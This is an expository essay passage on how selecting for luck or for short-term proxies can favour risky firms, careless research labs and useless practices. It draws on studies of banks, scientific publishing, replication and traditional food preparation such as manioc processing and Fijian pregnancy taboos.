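A skilled firm needs luck of 9 to reach 10, and an unskilled firm needs luck of 10. If luck has a long tail, 90% of the firms whose luck exceeds 9 also exceed 10, so the extra point from skill hardly matters. If luck follows a bell curve, even among firms whose luck exceeds 2, only 6% exceed 3, so a point of skill makes a large difference.

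Denrell and colleagues state the exact condition using the hazard function, h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f(x) is the probability density of luck at x and F(x) is the probability that luck is at most x. If h keeps rising with x, as it does for the bell curve, selection keeps increasing the share of skilled firms. If h eventually falls, that share falls too, and if h levels off, so does the share. Firms' yearly growth rates seem to follow a distribution whose hazard function levels off. Denrell and colleagues suggest this may help explain why productive firms grow only slightly faster than others.

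Three other conditions have to hold before stricter selection reduces skill:

- **Luck lasts.** If firms draw new luck every period, each round is a fresh test and the skilled share keeps rising, even with long-tailed luck.
- **Skill has a limited effect.** No amount of luck will let an untrained runner finish 100 metres in under ten seconds, but an unremarkable product can become a hit.
- **Survival depends on beating others.** If firms only have to reach a fixed level, the skilled share never falls.

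An industry in which customers prefer whatever product others already use could meet all of these conditions, because an early lead tends to last and grow. Copying survivors does not necessarily help either. In the simulations, the skilled share eventually declined even when new firms had a 90% chance of copying a survivor. The survivors' average performance keeps rising, however, so the decline in skill matters mainly when someone relies on them for a new task where their earlier luck does not carry over. Long-horizon decisions are often such tasks.

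### Why the very top can be worse than second best

Denrell and Liu found a related effect in 2012, which Liu and Tsay (2023) describe in *A normative theory of luck*. In their model, success leads to further success, but more strongly for some people than for others. If the strength of this feedback varies more than ability does, the most extreme results go mostly to people who had early luck and strong feedback. The best performers can then be less able, on average, than those just below them.

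Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40th to 45th. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. A record company seeking future hits would therefore have done better to sign the second group, although chart positions are only a rough measure of talent.

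Large contests also tend to reward whoever takes the most risk. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which the variability of a firm's results matters more, and their average less, as the number of competitors grows. If 90 careful firms average 8% growth with a standard deviation of 2 points, and ten reckless firms average 5% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a reckless firm will come first about nine times in ten.

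Competitors who understand this will take more risk. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) models a contest in which contestants can gamble with their performance as long as its average stays the same. As the contest becomes harder to win, they gamble more, and the results depend less on ability. Beyond a certain number of contestants, adding more never improves the expected ability of the winners. Organisers can sometimes select more able people by lowering the standard or inviting fewer candidates.

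### The same banks in two crises

Banks provide a test of whether firms become more cautious after a common shock. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and markets fell sharply around the world. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had almost never had a losing month before that spring, lost 44% of its capital that month. The Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, compared how 347 American banks fared in that crisis and in the one that began in 2007.

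Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis also tended to do badly in the crisis of 2007–2008. Each extra percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with an extra annualized loss of 0.66 points between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose 1998 returns were one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower were five percentage points more likely to fail in the later crisis, when the average failure rate was 7.5%. The link was strongest among the worst performers of 1998 and appeared only among banks larger than the median.

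Fahlenbrach and colleagues checked whether these banks were poor performers in general. Returns over a similar period in 1997 did not predict losses in the later crisis, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm period from July 2005 to December 2006. An investor who looked only at ordinary years would have missed the weakness. The link between losses in the two crises was no stronger at banks that had kept the same chief executive, so it probably reflects how the banks did business more than who ran them.

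Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises. If the two results had been unrelated, there would have been about 39, so the results were related, but many banks still moved into or out of the worst third. Before each crisis, the 51 had borrowed more heavily than other banks and relied more on short-term loans, which lenders can quickly refuse to renew. Their assets had also grown 45% faster than those of other banks before 1998 and 70% faster before 2007.

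The 1998 crisis thus hurt vulnerable banks without removing them. The banks' shares rose 18% on average in the six months after their low point, and the banks that had lost most in 1998 expanded faster than others from 2004 to 2006. The study covers only banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it cannot show how many vulnerable banks disappeared in between.

Some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought assets they thought were safer, which then failed unexpectedly. Fahlenbrach and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, although the worst performers still funded themselves in risky ways. They also note that the strategy may have been worthwhile for shareholders if the expected profits in good years outweighed the greater chance of failure.

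### When selection favours caution

Growth multiplies from year to year, so a large loss does more lasting harm than its effect on the average suggests. Suppose that the common shock in the earlier example destroys 60% of each risky firm's business instead of all of it. The risky firms' average growth is then 0.96 × 8% − 0.04 × 60%, or 5.3% a year, which is better than the safe firms' 5%. But their long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would lead to the same final size:

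1.08^0.96 × 0.40^0.04 ≈ 1.038

The risky firms therefore grow only 3.8% a year over the long run, and the safe firms eventually overtake them. The same principle explains why, in Blume and Easley's model, the trader who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth ends up owning everything. If a shock can wipe out a whole group, the group's geometric mean is zero, however fast it grows in other years.

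Biologists have long known that selection can work against a trait with a high average payoff if that payoff varies. Denrell and colleagues cite a 1966 paper by Dan Cohen for this result. Cohen studied annual plants in unpredictable weather. Suppose each seed that sprouts produces four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that good and bad years are equally common. A line whose seeds all sprout every year has the highest average, two new seeds per seed, but it dies out in the first bad year. If dormant seeds always survive, a line in which a third of the seeds sprout each year grows fastest in the long run, at about 15% a year. Biologists call this compromise bet-hedging.

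Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo applied the idea to behaviour in a model where individuals choose between two actions and their offspring inherit the tendency to choose one or the other. Suppose that nesting in a valley produces three offspring in a sunny season and none in a rainy one, that nesting on a hill does the reverse, and that 75% of seasons are sunny. If each individual's weather were independent, selection would favour always choosing the valley, which averages 2.25 offspring. But if everyone has the same weather, a single rainy season destroys any line that always chooses the valley. The fastest-growing line then chooses the valley 75% of the time and grows by about 71% per generation.

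An individual that nests on the hill seems to be making a mistake, since the valley is the better bet in any given season. No individual needs to understand why using both sites helps its line. Selection can therefore build in protection against a common shock, but only if shocks recur often enough. In the example of firms that lose 60%, one shock cancels about 34 years of the risky firms' gains on the safe firms. With a shock every 25 years on average, the safe firms' relative size doubles only about every 60 years. If shocks came less than once in 35 years on average, the risky firms would win even in the long run.

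Some firms also have to still be cautious when the shock comes, because even a crisis that strongly favours caution cannot select for it if no cautious firms are left. Suppose there are 100 cautious firms, and each year 5% of those remaining give up and copy their faster-growing rivals. After 25 years, about 28 will still be cautious. If 20% give up each year, there will probably be none.

Selection against variable results can also remove useful strategies. Denrell and colleagues describe work by Levinthal and Posen in which firms that adapt by learning do better on average in the long run, but often fail before then because their early results vary more. In a simulation by Denrell and March, firms with a technology that started badly and improved with practice tended to close before they saw the benefit, and the technology became less common even though it was better in the long term.

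## Selection on short-term measures in science and organisations

A firm that closes before a slow technology becomes profitable has been judged on its early results rather than its long-run value. Universities judge scientists in a similar way when they hire and promote them by counting their papers. The count is a proxy, a measure used in place of the result wanted, which here is reliable knowledge. A paper adds to the count as soon as a journal publishes it, but other researchers may take decades to find out whether its claim is true.

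Competition for research posts makes this selection strong. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite a study of the French research agency CNRS, where newly hired evolutionary biologists averaged 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. They argue that such competition spreads poor research methods even if every scientist is honest.

### A model of competing laboratories

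Their simulated community has 100 laboratories, which differ in power and effort. Power is the chance that a lab gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. Effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, is the care that a lab takes to avoid false positives, which are positive results for false hypotheses. In the simplest version, each round has six steps:

1. Each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), where e is its effort, so careful labs complete fewer studies.
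2. The lab picks a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true.
3. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, the lab's power. A false one gives a positive result with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e).
4. The lab publishes every positive result and earns a point for it. Negative results go unpublished.
5. The oldest of ten randomly drawn labs closes.
6. Among another ten, the lab with the most points founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes.

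With power fixed at 80%, these rules imply the following output:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | True findings among them | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

Labs in the model start with an effort of 75. Less careful labs publish more, start more new labs and pass on their methods, so average effort falls towards the minimum. Careless labs also publish slightly more true findings, because the model assumes that lower effort does not reduce power, but readers cannot tell these findings from the false ones. If effort is fixed and power can change, power rises until every study has a positive result.

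No lab in the model cheats or responds to the rewards. Each keeps the same methods for life, and new labs inherit them in good faith. As with Alchian's travellers, the environment selects certain methods without anyone choosing them for their success. In terms of Price's equation, effort falls because its covariance with fitness is negative.

The simulation is better evidence about the direction of change than about its speed. It replaces one lab per round, so a million rounds replace the whole community about 10,000 times, far more than has happened in real science. But real scientists can copy a successful rival's methods in mid-career, which would make the decline faster.

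Deliberate gaming can add to the effect. Goodhart's law is usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law is that using a measure to make decisions also distorts the activity it monitors. Smaldino and McElreath give the example of the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. As a test, some researchers posted six fake papers that cited their own work extensively, and their scores on Google Scholar rose sharply.

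### Low statistical power since 1960

Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence of this process in statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Power in the model is broader and covers a lab's whole chain of inference. Recruiting more participants to raise statistical power is closer to increasing effort in the model than to increasing power.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen called for higher statistical power in 1962, and many others have done so since. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect (a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation) was only 24%, with no sign of an increase over the period.

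Running studies with low statistical power can help a researcher's career. A study comparing two groups needs about 80 people in each to detect an effect this small with 24% power, and about 390 in each for 80% power. A lab could therefore run five small studies for roughly the cost of one large one. If 10% of its hypotheses are true and 5% of tests on false hypotheses come out positive, the five small studies will produce nearly three times as many positive results as the large one. But 65% of those results will be false, compared with 36% for large studies.

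The survey supports the model only moderately, because the model predicts a decline in statistical power and the data show no change. Selection for quick results may have cancelled out the reformers' efforts, but power would also have stayed flat if most researchers had ignored them.

### Why replication helps so little

Scientists can expose false findings by repeating studies. Smaldino and McElreath added replication to the model on very favourable terms. Journals published every replication, and a lab earned half as much for one as for a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned from publishing it. Effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly when replications made up a fixed 25% or 50% of all studies.

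To find out why, they compared labs with efforts of 75 and 15 in a version without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs could score higher on average because they suffered fewer penalties. But the highest scores still went to careless labs that had escaped exposure, and in the evolving version new labs descend from the highest scorers. If five of the ten labs in a draw are careless and each has a 70% chance of exposure, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one escapes, and it will probably have more papers than any careful lab. As with funds that conceal a tail risk, the careless labs that have been lucky so far look best.

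Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. They confirmed the main results but found a programming error that had kept a lab's inherited tendency to replicate from affecting what it did. In the corrected model, replication first grew until it made up nearly all research. Effort fell anyway because the number of replications was a proxy with the same weakness as the first one, since labs earned the same reward for a replication however badly they did it. If we ignore later bonuses and penalties, new studies earn more than replications once more than half of the new studies come out positive, which happens when effort drops below about 4. The labs then returned to new hypotheses, and the false-positive rate rose to 67%.

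### Changing what science rewards

Later models show that different rules can reverse the decline. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) added research grants, which labs needed to keep working. Universities still favoured productive labs, but funders could counteract that pressure.

Giving grants at random did no better in the long run than giving them to the labs with the most papers, because a lottery does not counteract the pressure from hiring. Funding the most rigorous labs kept false findings rare, especially when grants were small and labs had to apply often. A lottery limited to labs that met a standard of rigour also worked, and the standard did not have to be high. Excluding labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more reduced the share of false findings by 60% in many cases.

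Other reforms did little unless funders also rewarded rigour. Publishing negative results helped only if they earned almost as much credit as positive ones, and peer review improved labs' methods only if it caught nearly every error. Very good but imperfect peer review improved only the published literature.

These results may be too optimistic, since careful work takes no extra time in the 2019 model. In the 2016 model, labs that put in less effort complete more studies, so labs with an effort of 1 would still publish 60% more than labs with an effort of 75 even if journals published every study.

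Funders also have to recognise rigour. People can do this to some extent, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Two methods of collecting human forecasts correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication results by their best measures, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed a different assumption by letting effort improve a lab's choice of hypotheses as well as its tests. When every hypothesis had the same chance of being true, whether 1% or 25%, effort collapsed as before. But when effort could raise that chance from 1% towards 25%, labs became more careful, and false positives stayed near the lowest rate their methods allowed. Labs that put in less effort chose worse hypotheses. They still tested these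 with some care, so they rejected most of them and published less.

In this model, selection on the number of papers can favour good research because careful labs publish more. The outcome depends on how careful a field's labs are at the start, since labs that are already careless enough keep getting worse. Replication alone cannot prevent this decline, but it makes good research easier to sustain in fields with good theory.

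### Cautious research and what students inherit

Selection may also affect how ambitious research is. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2017) adapted the laboratory model to compare cautious and risky projects. Cautious projects succeed 80% of the time and earn one point of credit. Risky projects succeed less often but earn more, and some of the labs that take them on are much better than others at choosing which ones to pursue.

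Selection alone tended to favour the risky labs, even when they earned less on average. In one setting, where a risky success was worth seven points, the average risky lab earned about 0.36 points per project, compared with 0.8 for cautious labs, but the best risky labs could earn up to 1.26. New labs mostly descended from these top performers, and stronger competition increased their advantage.

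But when students of risky labs could not inherit their supervisors' success rate, cautious research usually took over. A student can learn to document salamander ecology from someone who does it well, but Einstein's students could not simply repeat his success. O'Connor presents the model as only a possible explanation for scientific caution. It suggests that rewarding bold successes more generously may not be enough if the ability behind them cannot be passed on.

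### Has research become more reliable?

Psychology has changed considerably since failed replications became a public concern around 2012. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. Results that barely pass the usual test of statistical significance, which have a poor record in replications, have become less common in every subdiscipline.

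Larger samples are part of the reason. Bogdan's Association for Psychological Science summary, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, reports that the median social psychology study had 80 to 100 participants for much of 2004 to 2014 and now has about 250. For a comparison of two equal groups, that increase raises the power to detect a small effect from about 16% to about 35%, so most such studies would still miss it.

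Rewards have changed too, though unevenly. Articles with stronger results now appear more often in top journals and receive more citations, but researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest results. Bogdan estimates that those universities' preference for laborious and subtle topics explains two thirds of this tendency.

Direct tests of replicability mostly cover older work. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% replicated, and the typical effect was less than half as large as in the original studies. Replication rates did not differ significantly by year of publication. The Center for Open Science notes that later reforms may have made research more reliable, but these tests could not detect such an improvement.

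The improvement in psychology is evidence that decline is not inevitable. But it followed a deliberate campaign for larger samples and stricter methods, so it is little evidence of what competition for publications would have done by itself.

### Fads and sales targets in firms

Firms also rely on a proxy when they use recent profits to decide whose practices to copy. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models firms that respond to apparent failure by imitating their most successful peers. In the model, practices spread in waves even when they are worthless, though cycles of fashion are most robust when the practices bring modest benefits.

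A useless practice can seem to work. Suppose profits depend only on luck, and disappointed firms copy a practice used by the most profitable firm. Once 60% of firms have adopted it, there is a 60% chance that next year's most profitable firm uses it too, which looks like further evidence in its favour. But adopters do no better than before, so many soon start looking for something else.

Real managers seem to behave somewhat as the model describes. *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) studied managers' reports from teams that compared their company's methods with those of others. The reports fitted the model's account, in which problems lead firms to copy success stories, but the managers also paid close attention to prestigious firms.

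An internal target can do more lasting damage than a fad. The American bank Wells Fargo judged its branches partly by how many products they sold to each customer. This seemed sensible, since customers with several accounts tend to be profitable and loyal. But employees who missed their sales targets risked losing their jobs, and between 2002 and 2016 staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. For years, the practice made the bank look better at building long-term relationships with customers while it was damaging them. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. By then the Federal Reserve had restricted the bank's growth, and it did not lift the restriction until 2025.

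### When a proxy is safe

Price's equation helps to explain why a proxy can work at first and fail later. Suppose a lab's output equals its skill plus its corner-cutting, and its reliability equals its skill minus its corner-cutting. If the two traits vary independently, then

Cov(output, reliability) = Var(skill) − Var(corner-cutting)

Selecting the most productive labs therefore favours reliable ones as long as labs differ more in skill than in corner-cutting. If the standard deviations are 4 points for skill and 1 for corner-cutting, the covariance between productivity and reliability is 16 − 1, or 15. But selection may leave labs with similar levels of skill while new shortcuts keep appearing. If the standard deviations change to 1 and 2, the covariance becomes 1 − 4, or −3, and the same selection favours unreliable labs.

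Imperfect copying can cause harm even sooner. If students inherit their supervisors' shortcuts but not their skill, each round of selection increases corner-cutting and leaves skill unchanged. Reliability then falls while the most productive labs are still more reliable than average.

Selecting on a proxy is safe only if the proxy keeps predicting the long-run result among the variants that selection makes common, including in the traits they pass on. A good correlation in the original population does not guarantee this, whether the proxy is a count of papers, sales per customer or users' approval of an AI system's answers. Someone has to keep checking the highest scorers against the long-run result. If that result takes thirty years to arrive, many rounds of selection may pass before anyone discovers that the proxy has stopped working.

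## Traditional practices that protect against delayed harms

Some traditional ways of preparing food prevent illnesses that take months or years to appear, although the cooks know nothing about the chemistry and may be guided mainly by a proxy such as taste. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich regards such methods as products of cultural evolution, in which people copy one another over many generations and useful variants spread. These methods are probably the best evidence that a population can solve a problem that none of its members understands.

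### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root and a staple food in much of the tropics. According to The Conversation, its cells contain two chemicals, linamarin and linamarase, which react and release cyanide when the cells are crushed. A large dose can kill, and small doses over a long time can cause a swollen thyroid or nerve damage. According to the Australian National University, one nerve disorder linked to long exposure usually develops over months or years and mostly affects people in middle age or later.

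The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon prefer the more toxic varieties, partly because they yield more, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. Tukanoan women prepare them in stages:

1. They scrape and grate the roots, which breaks open the cells and lets the two chemicals react.
2. They wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre.
3. They boil the liquid, which drives off cyanide, and drink it.
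4. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for about two days, during which more of the poison escapes.
5. They bake the starch and fibre into bread.

The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day, so shortening it is always tempting. The early stages remove most of the cyanide and the bitter taste. A cook who then skipped the two days of standing would save time, and nobody would fall ill that week. If her family developed nerve damage years later, she would have little reason to blame the bread. Henrich adds that people whose methods work rarely see a poisoning they could learn from. He concludes that they keep the last stage because they trust their community's customs more than their own judgement.

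Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the standing time affects the food. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture the Tukanoans prefer, and that it takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin concede that people may have acquired this taste by eating what their neighbours ate. They suggest testing this by offering people from other cultures bread made with and without the standing time.

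Taste could explain why cooks keep the last stage, but not why the bread they like is also safer. That may be a coincidence, or families with other tastes may have fared worse.

### What happened when villagers shortened the process

The Portuguese brought bitter manioc from the Amazon to the Congo basin in 1558, according to the Fogarty International Center, an American health research agency. People there made it safe by soaking the roots in water. *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, describes how people in one region abandoned part of this method.

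Villagers in Bandundu remembered soaking roots for four or five nights until 1975, when a new highway to the capital, Kinshasa, brought traders with lorries. The traders wanted roots soaked for only two or three nights because softer ones broke on the journey. Women in a hurry to sell cut the soaking to one or two nights, and in the dry season their families often ate these roots too. An earlier study had linked such shortcuts to konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs. In neighbouring Bas-Zaire, where women treated four nights as the minimum, researchers found no shortcuts and no reported outbreaks.

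The women of Bandundu knew that short soaking could cause vomiting and dizziness within hours. Researchers interviewed 50 of them, and 58% said they took shortcuts to sell more. Poverty therefore explains the shorter soaking better than ignorance of the immediate symptoms does.

The slower dangers were much harder to judge, and a cook who experimented could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Banea and colleagues had two local women prepare flour by three shortcut methods, then measured the poison that remained. The safe limit is 10 milligrams of cyanide equivalents per kilogram. Flour from small pieces of root soaked for one night contained 26 milligrams, but a similar product soaked for two nights contained 185. The extra night softened the roots, so the pieces dried faster, and the poison nearly stops breaking down once the pulp is dry.

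Women in Bas-Zaire counted the nights that the roots soaked, a rule that nobody in Bandundu mentioned. Here too the safe method had an immediate benefit, since their main dish requires soft, well-soaked roots. Banea and colleagues suggest that health advice in Bandundu could be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

### Maize and pellagra

People who live mainly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, a sometimes fatal disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin. Maize contains niacin, but mostly in a form the body cannot absorb. Native Americans cooked maize with an alkali such as lime or wood ash, which releases the vitamin.

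Europeans adopted the plant without the treatment. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* reports that about three million Americans developed the deficiency and up to 100,000 died. Scientists did not identify the missing vitamin until 1937.

The alkali also loosens the grain's hull and helps the ground maize hold together as dough. Cooks could see these effects the same day, so they may have adopted the treatment for convenience. Settlers who ground their maize in mills and ate it as porridge needed neither effect, so they would not have had this reason to copy the treatment.

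### Fish taboos in Fiji

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) examines how people in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, pass on protective taboos against eating certain foods during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Large reef fish there can carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain. The toxin causes illness that can last for months, and it can harm a foetus or reach an infant through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

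The researchers asked women about 17 foods, from moray eels to yams. More than 87% said that pregnant women must avoid each of the five toxic kinds on the list: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. No harmless food came close to that level of agreement. The team then took reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women had suffered fish poisoning at different times of life:

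| Period | Poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4.3% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |
| Rest of adult life | 7.0% |

The rate was about 40% lower in pregnancy and 60% lower during breastfeeding. The reduction in pregnancy is nearer 30% if the first months are excluded, when nausea leads many women to avoid all fish. No woman could have detected this effect from her own life, because the women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and each could expect only about 0.12 poisonings in that time with the taboos, compared with 0.19 at the ordinary rate.

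Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that other changes in behaviour might explain the lower rates. Nearly everyone observed the taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them. The rates also depend on memory, and 4.3% implies only about nine poisonings during all these pregnancies. The close match between the forbidden species and the toxic ones is stronger evidence than the rates.

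Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any taboo from direct experience. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, but almost a third also mentioned elders and nearly a quarter mentioned "wise women", whom villagers respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. A few women had great influence. One received 60 nominations as a wise woman, while 111 villagers received none.

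The same learning also spread useless taboos. Between 13% and 37% of women avoided foods such as octopus, pork and freshwater eels during pregnancy. Freshwater eels are harmless, but villagers see them as similar to moray eels, and some women had probably extended the moray eel taboo to them.

Fiji may also be an unusually successful case. In South Africa, *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* found no established link between the foods that pregnant women avoided and the harms they feared. Some women believed that eating fish, potatoes or peaches during pregnancy gave children ringworm. The meta-analysis *Food taboos during pregnancy* suggests that most such taboos among farming peoples are meant to prevent large babies and difficult births. These taboos could be useful, but a mother who eats less also risks malnutrition.

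### Four ways for a practice to spread

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) distinguish several processes that shape a culture. These processes differ greatly in speed and in how much they require anyone to understand.

**Individual insight.** People invent and adjust practices on purpose. A cook who notices that boiled manioc tastes less bitter needs no help from selection.

Learners often cannot tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, so they copy them all. Slate Star Codex quotes Henrich's example of a basketball star who might owe his success to training, sleep, prayer or carrots. Copying everything preserves useful habits that nobody has identified, along with many useless ones.

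Conformity protects a common practice from copying errors, which is the loss that the Price equation's transmission term measures, but it holds back a good new practice while that practice is rare. Suppose each learner asks three people and does what most of them do. A practice that 80% of people follow rises to about 90% in the next generation, and one that 20% follow falls to about 10%.

Groups with better customs may outlast or absorb their rivals. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated the speed of this process from records of warfare in highland New Guinea. In five populations, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups broke up per generation, and the typical rate was probably 10% to 20%. They concluded that a rare but favourable custom could become common in about a thousand years.

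Even that pace requires a custom with a large effect. If 10% of groups without the custom break up each generation and groups with it never do, the custom takes about 44 generations, or 1,100 years, to spread from 1% of groups to half. If it only lowers the break-up rate from 15% to 14%, the same spread takes nearly 10,000 years. A food taboo that slightly improves infants' health would do little to help a clan win a war.

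Defeated New Guinea clans seldom died out. Most of their members fled and joined other groups, where they could have kept their old habits or adopted new ones. The records also contain little about which customs helped the winners. Richerson and colleagues give a clearer example from southern Sudan, where marriage payments helped the Nuer hold together larger tribes than their neighbours, the Dinka, did. The Nuer could therefore raise larger forces, and they expanded rapidly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

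Group survival is a plausible explanation for customs that determine which group wins a conflict. Copying within the group is a more likely explanation for food preparation customs, because it can work within a lifetime and does not require any group to disappear.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment on whether copying can improve a technology when its users' understanding does not improve. Maxime Derex and colleagues gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and then passed the settings and results of the last two to the next student in the chain.

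By the end of the chains, the wheel's typical time had fallen from about 29 seconds to 25, close to the best possible time of about 23. The students also took a test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the last 4.5, so the wheel had improved without any gain in understanding.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Wheels improved at about the same rate. Most theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors that matter, how far the weights lie from the centre and whether the wheel is balanced. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but explored less and understood the other worse.

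Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the experiment, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided settings that would obviously have slowed the wheel. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays a part. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve a device beyond what they can explain, but it does not show that they can do so without any understanding.

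The wheel also gave each student an exact score within half a minute. An experiment closer to the manioc case would withhold the scores until long after the students had passed on their settings.

### Remedies that persisted without working

European physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years. The results were frequent and obvious, but physicians could not see what would have happened without the bleeding. If 80% of patients would recover from a fever untreated and bleeding lowered this to 75%, a physician would still see most patients recover. Detecting the harm reliably would take about 1,100 patients in each of two comparable groups, and hardly anyone kept records of such groups before the nineteenth century.

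A harmful remedy can even spread because it fails. Mark Tanaka, Jeremy Kendal and Kevin Laland modelled people who copy the treatments they see others use. If one remedy cures an illness in two days and another leaves the patient ill for ten, onlookers have five times as many days to see and copy the useless one. Patients are more likely to give up a remedy that does not work, but in some conditions the extra days of exposure outweigh this.

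Divination persists for a similar reason. A diviner who guesses the sex of unborn children will be right about half the time. If satisfied clients mention the result 80% of the time and disappointed ones only 40%, two thirds of the stories people hear will be about successes. Copying the most respected diviner would not help, since the respect comes from the same stories.

Researchers can also mistake a harmless habit for an adaptation. Henrich and Henrich cite the argument that people in hot climates use more spices because spices kill germs in meat. Lindell Bromham and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. Neighbouring and related cultures share recipes, so their cuisines are not independent evidence. After allowing for this, the team found that temperature did not explain the use of spices.

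*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues more broadly against trusting tradition. Large cultures rarely die out, and when one does, the cause seldom has much to do with any one of its thousands of practices. Fashions, neighbours and new technology also keep changing those practices, so even a useful discovery is likely to be lost. Folk medicine varies greatly within small regions, which would be surprising if selection had found the remedies that work. The essay argues that traditional farming is fairly well adapted because farmers get regular and important feedback, but that hardly any traditional medicine works beyond simple cases such as setting bones.

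This argument is convincing against selection among whole cultures, but weaker against copying within a village, which is how the Fijian women learned their taboos. Still, people who copy need some sign of who is doing well, and in medicine that sign is often misleading.

### Frequency, visibility and faithful copying

Manioc and maize are daily foods, so households in one village prepare them thousands of times a year. Bleedings and births are common across a whole country, but any one healer sees few comparable cases. Customs that guard against rare events, such as disasters, are tested far less often.

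Whether a harm has a visible sign seems to matter more than how often it occurs. In most of the successful cases, a quick sign accompanied the slow harm. Manioc that is still dangerous is often bitter, badly soaked roots make poor dough, and the fish that threaten a foetus also make adults ill. People could act on the quick sign and be protected from the slow harm without knowing about it. The last stage of manioc preparation is the practice most likely to lack such a sign, so Dufour's remark about taste is especially important.

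Practices also differ in how faithfully people can copy them. A rule such as "four nights" is easier to pass on exactly than a healer's judgement about when to bleed a patient. But faithful copying preserves bad practices equally well. European medical schools, for example, taught bloodletting from authoritative texts for centuries.

### Selection among modern cultures

The economist Robin Hanson has recently argued that selection among large cultures has weakened. In his account, thousands of peasant cultures once differed from one another and often suffered famine, war or plague, so those with harmful customs tended to disappear. Trade and mass media have since merged them into a few large cultures that rarely collapse, while activists and fashions now change their values faster. He calls the result cultural drift, and his main example of a harmful change is the fall in birth rates below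 the level that keeps a population stable.

A comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, gives a biological parallel for the loss of variety. The number of species on an island grows with roughly the 0.29 power of its area, so an island a tenth as large has about half as many species. Ten such islands could therefore hold up to five times as many species as one large island of the same total area.

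One objection is that selection among cultures may never have been strong enough for its loss to matter. If a favourable custom took a thousand years to spread among New Guinea clans, selection among clans could not have corrected customs that changed every few generations. Hanson could reply that premodern customs changed much more slowly, and that conformity within small groups kept each group's customs distinct.

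Modern societies can also correct mistakes without any society having to collapse. Physicians, for example, gave up routine bleeding after they began to count and compare cases. This method works best where researchers can measure the harm within a few years, so it offers less protection against a change in values whose effects take a century to appear.

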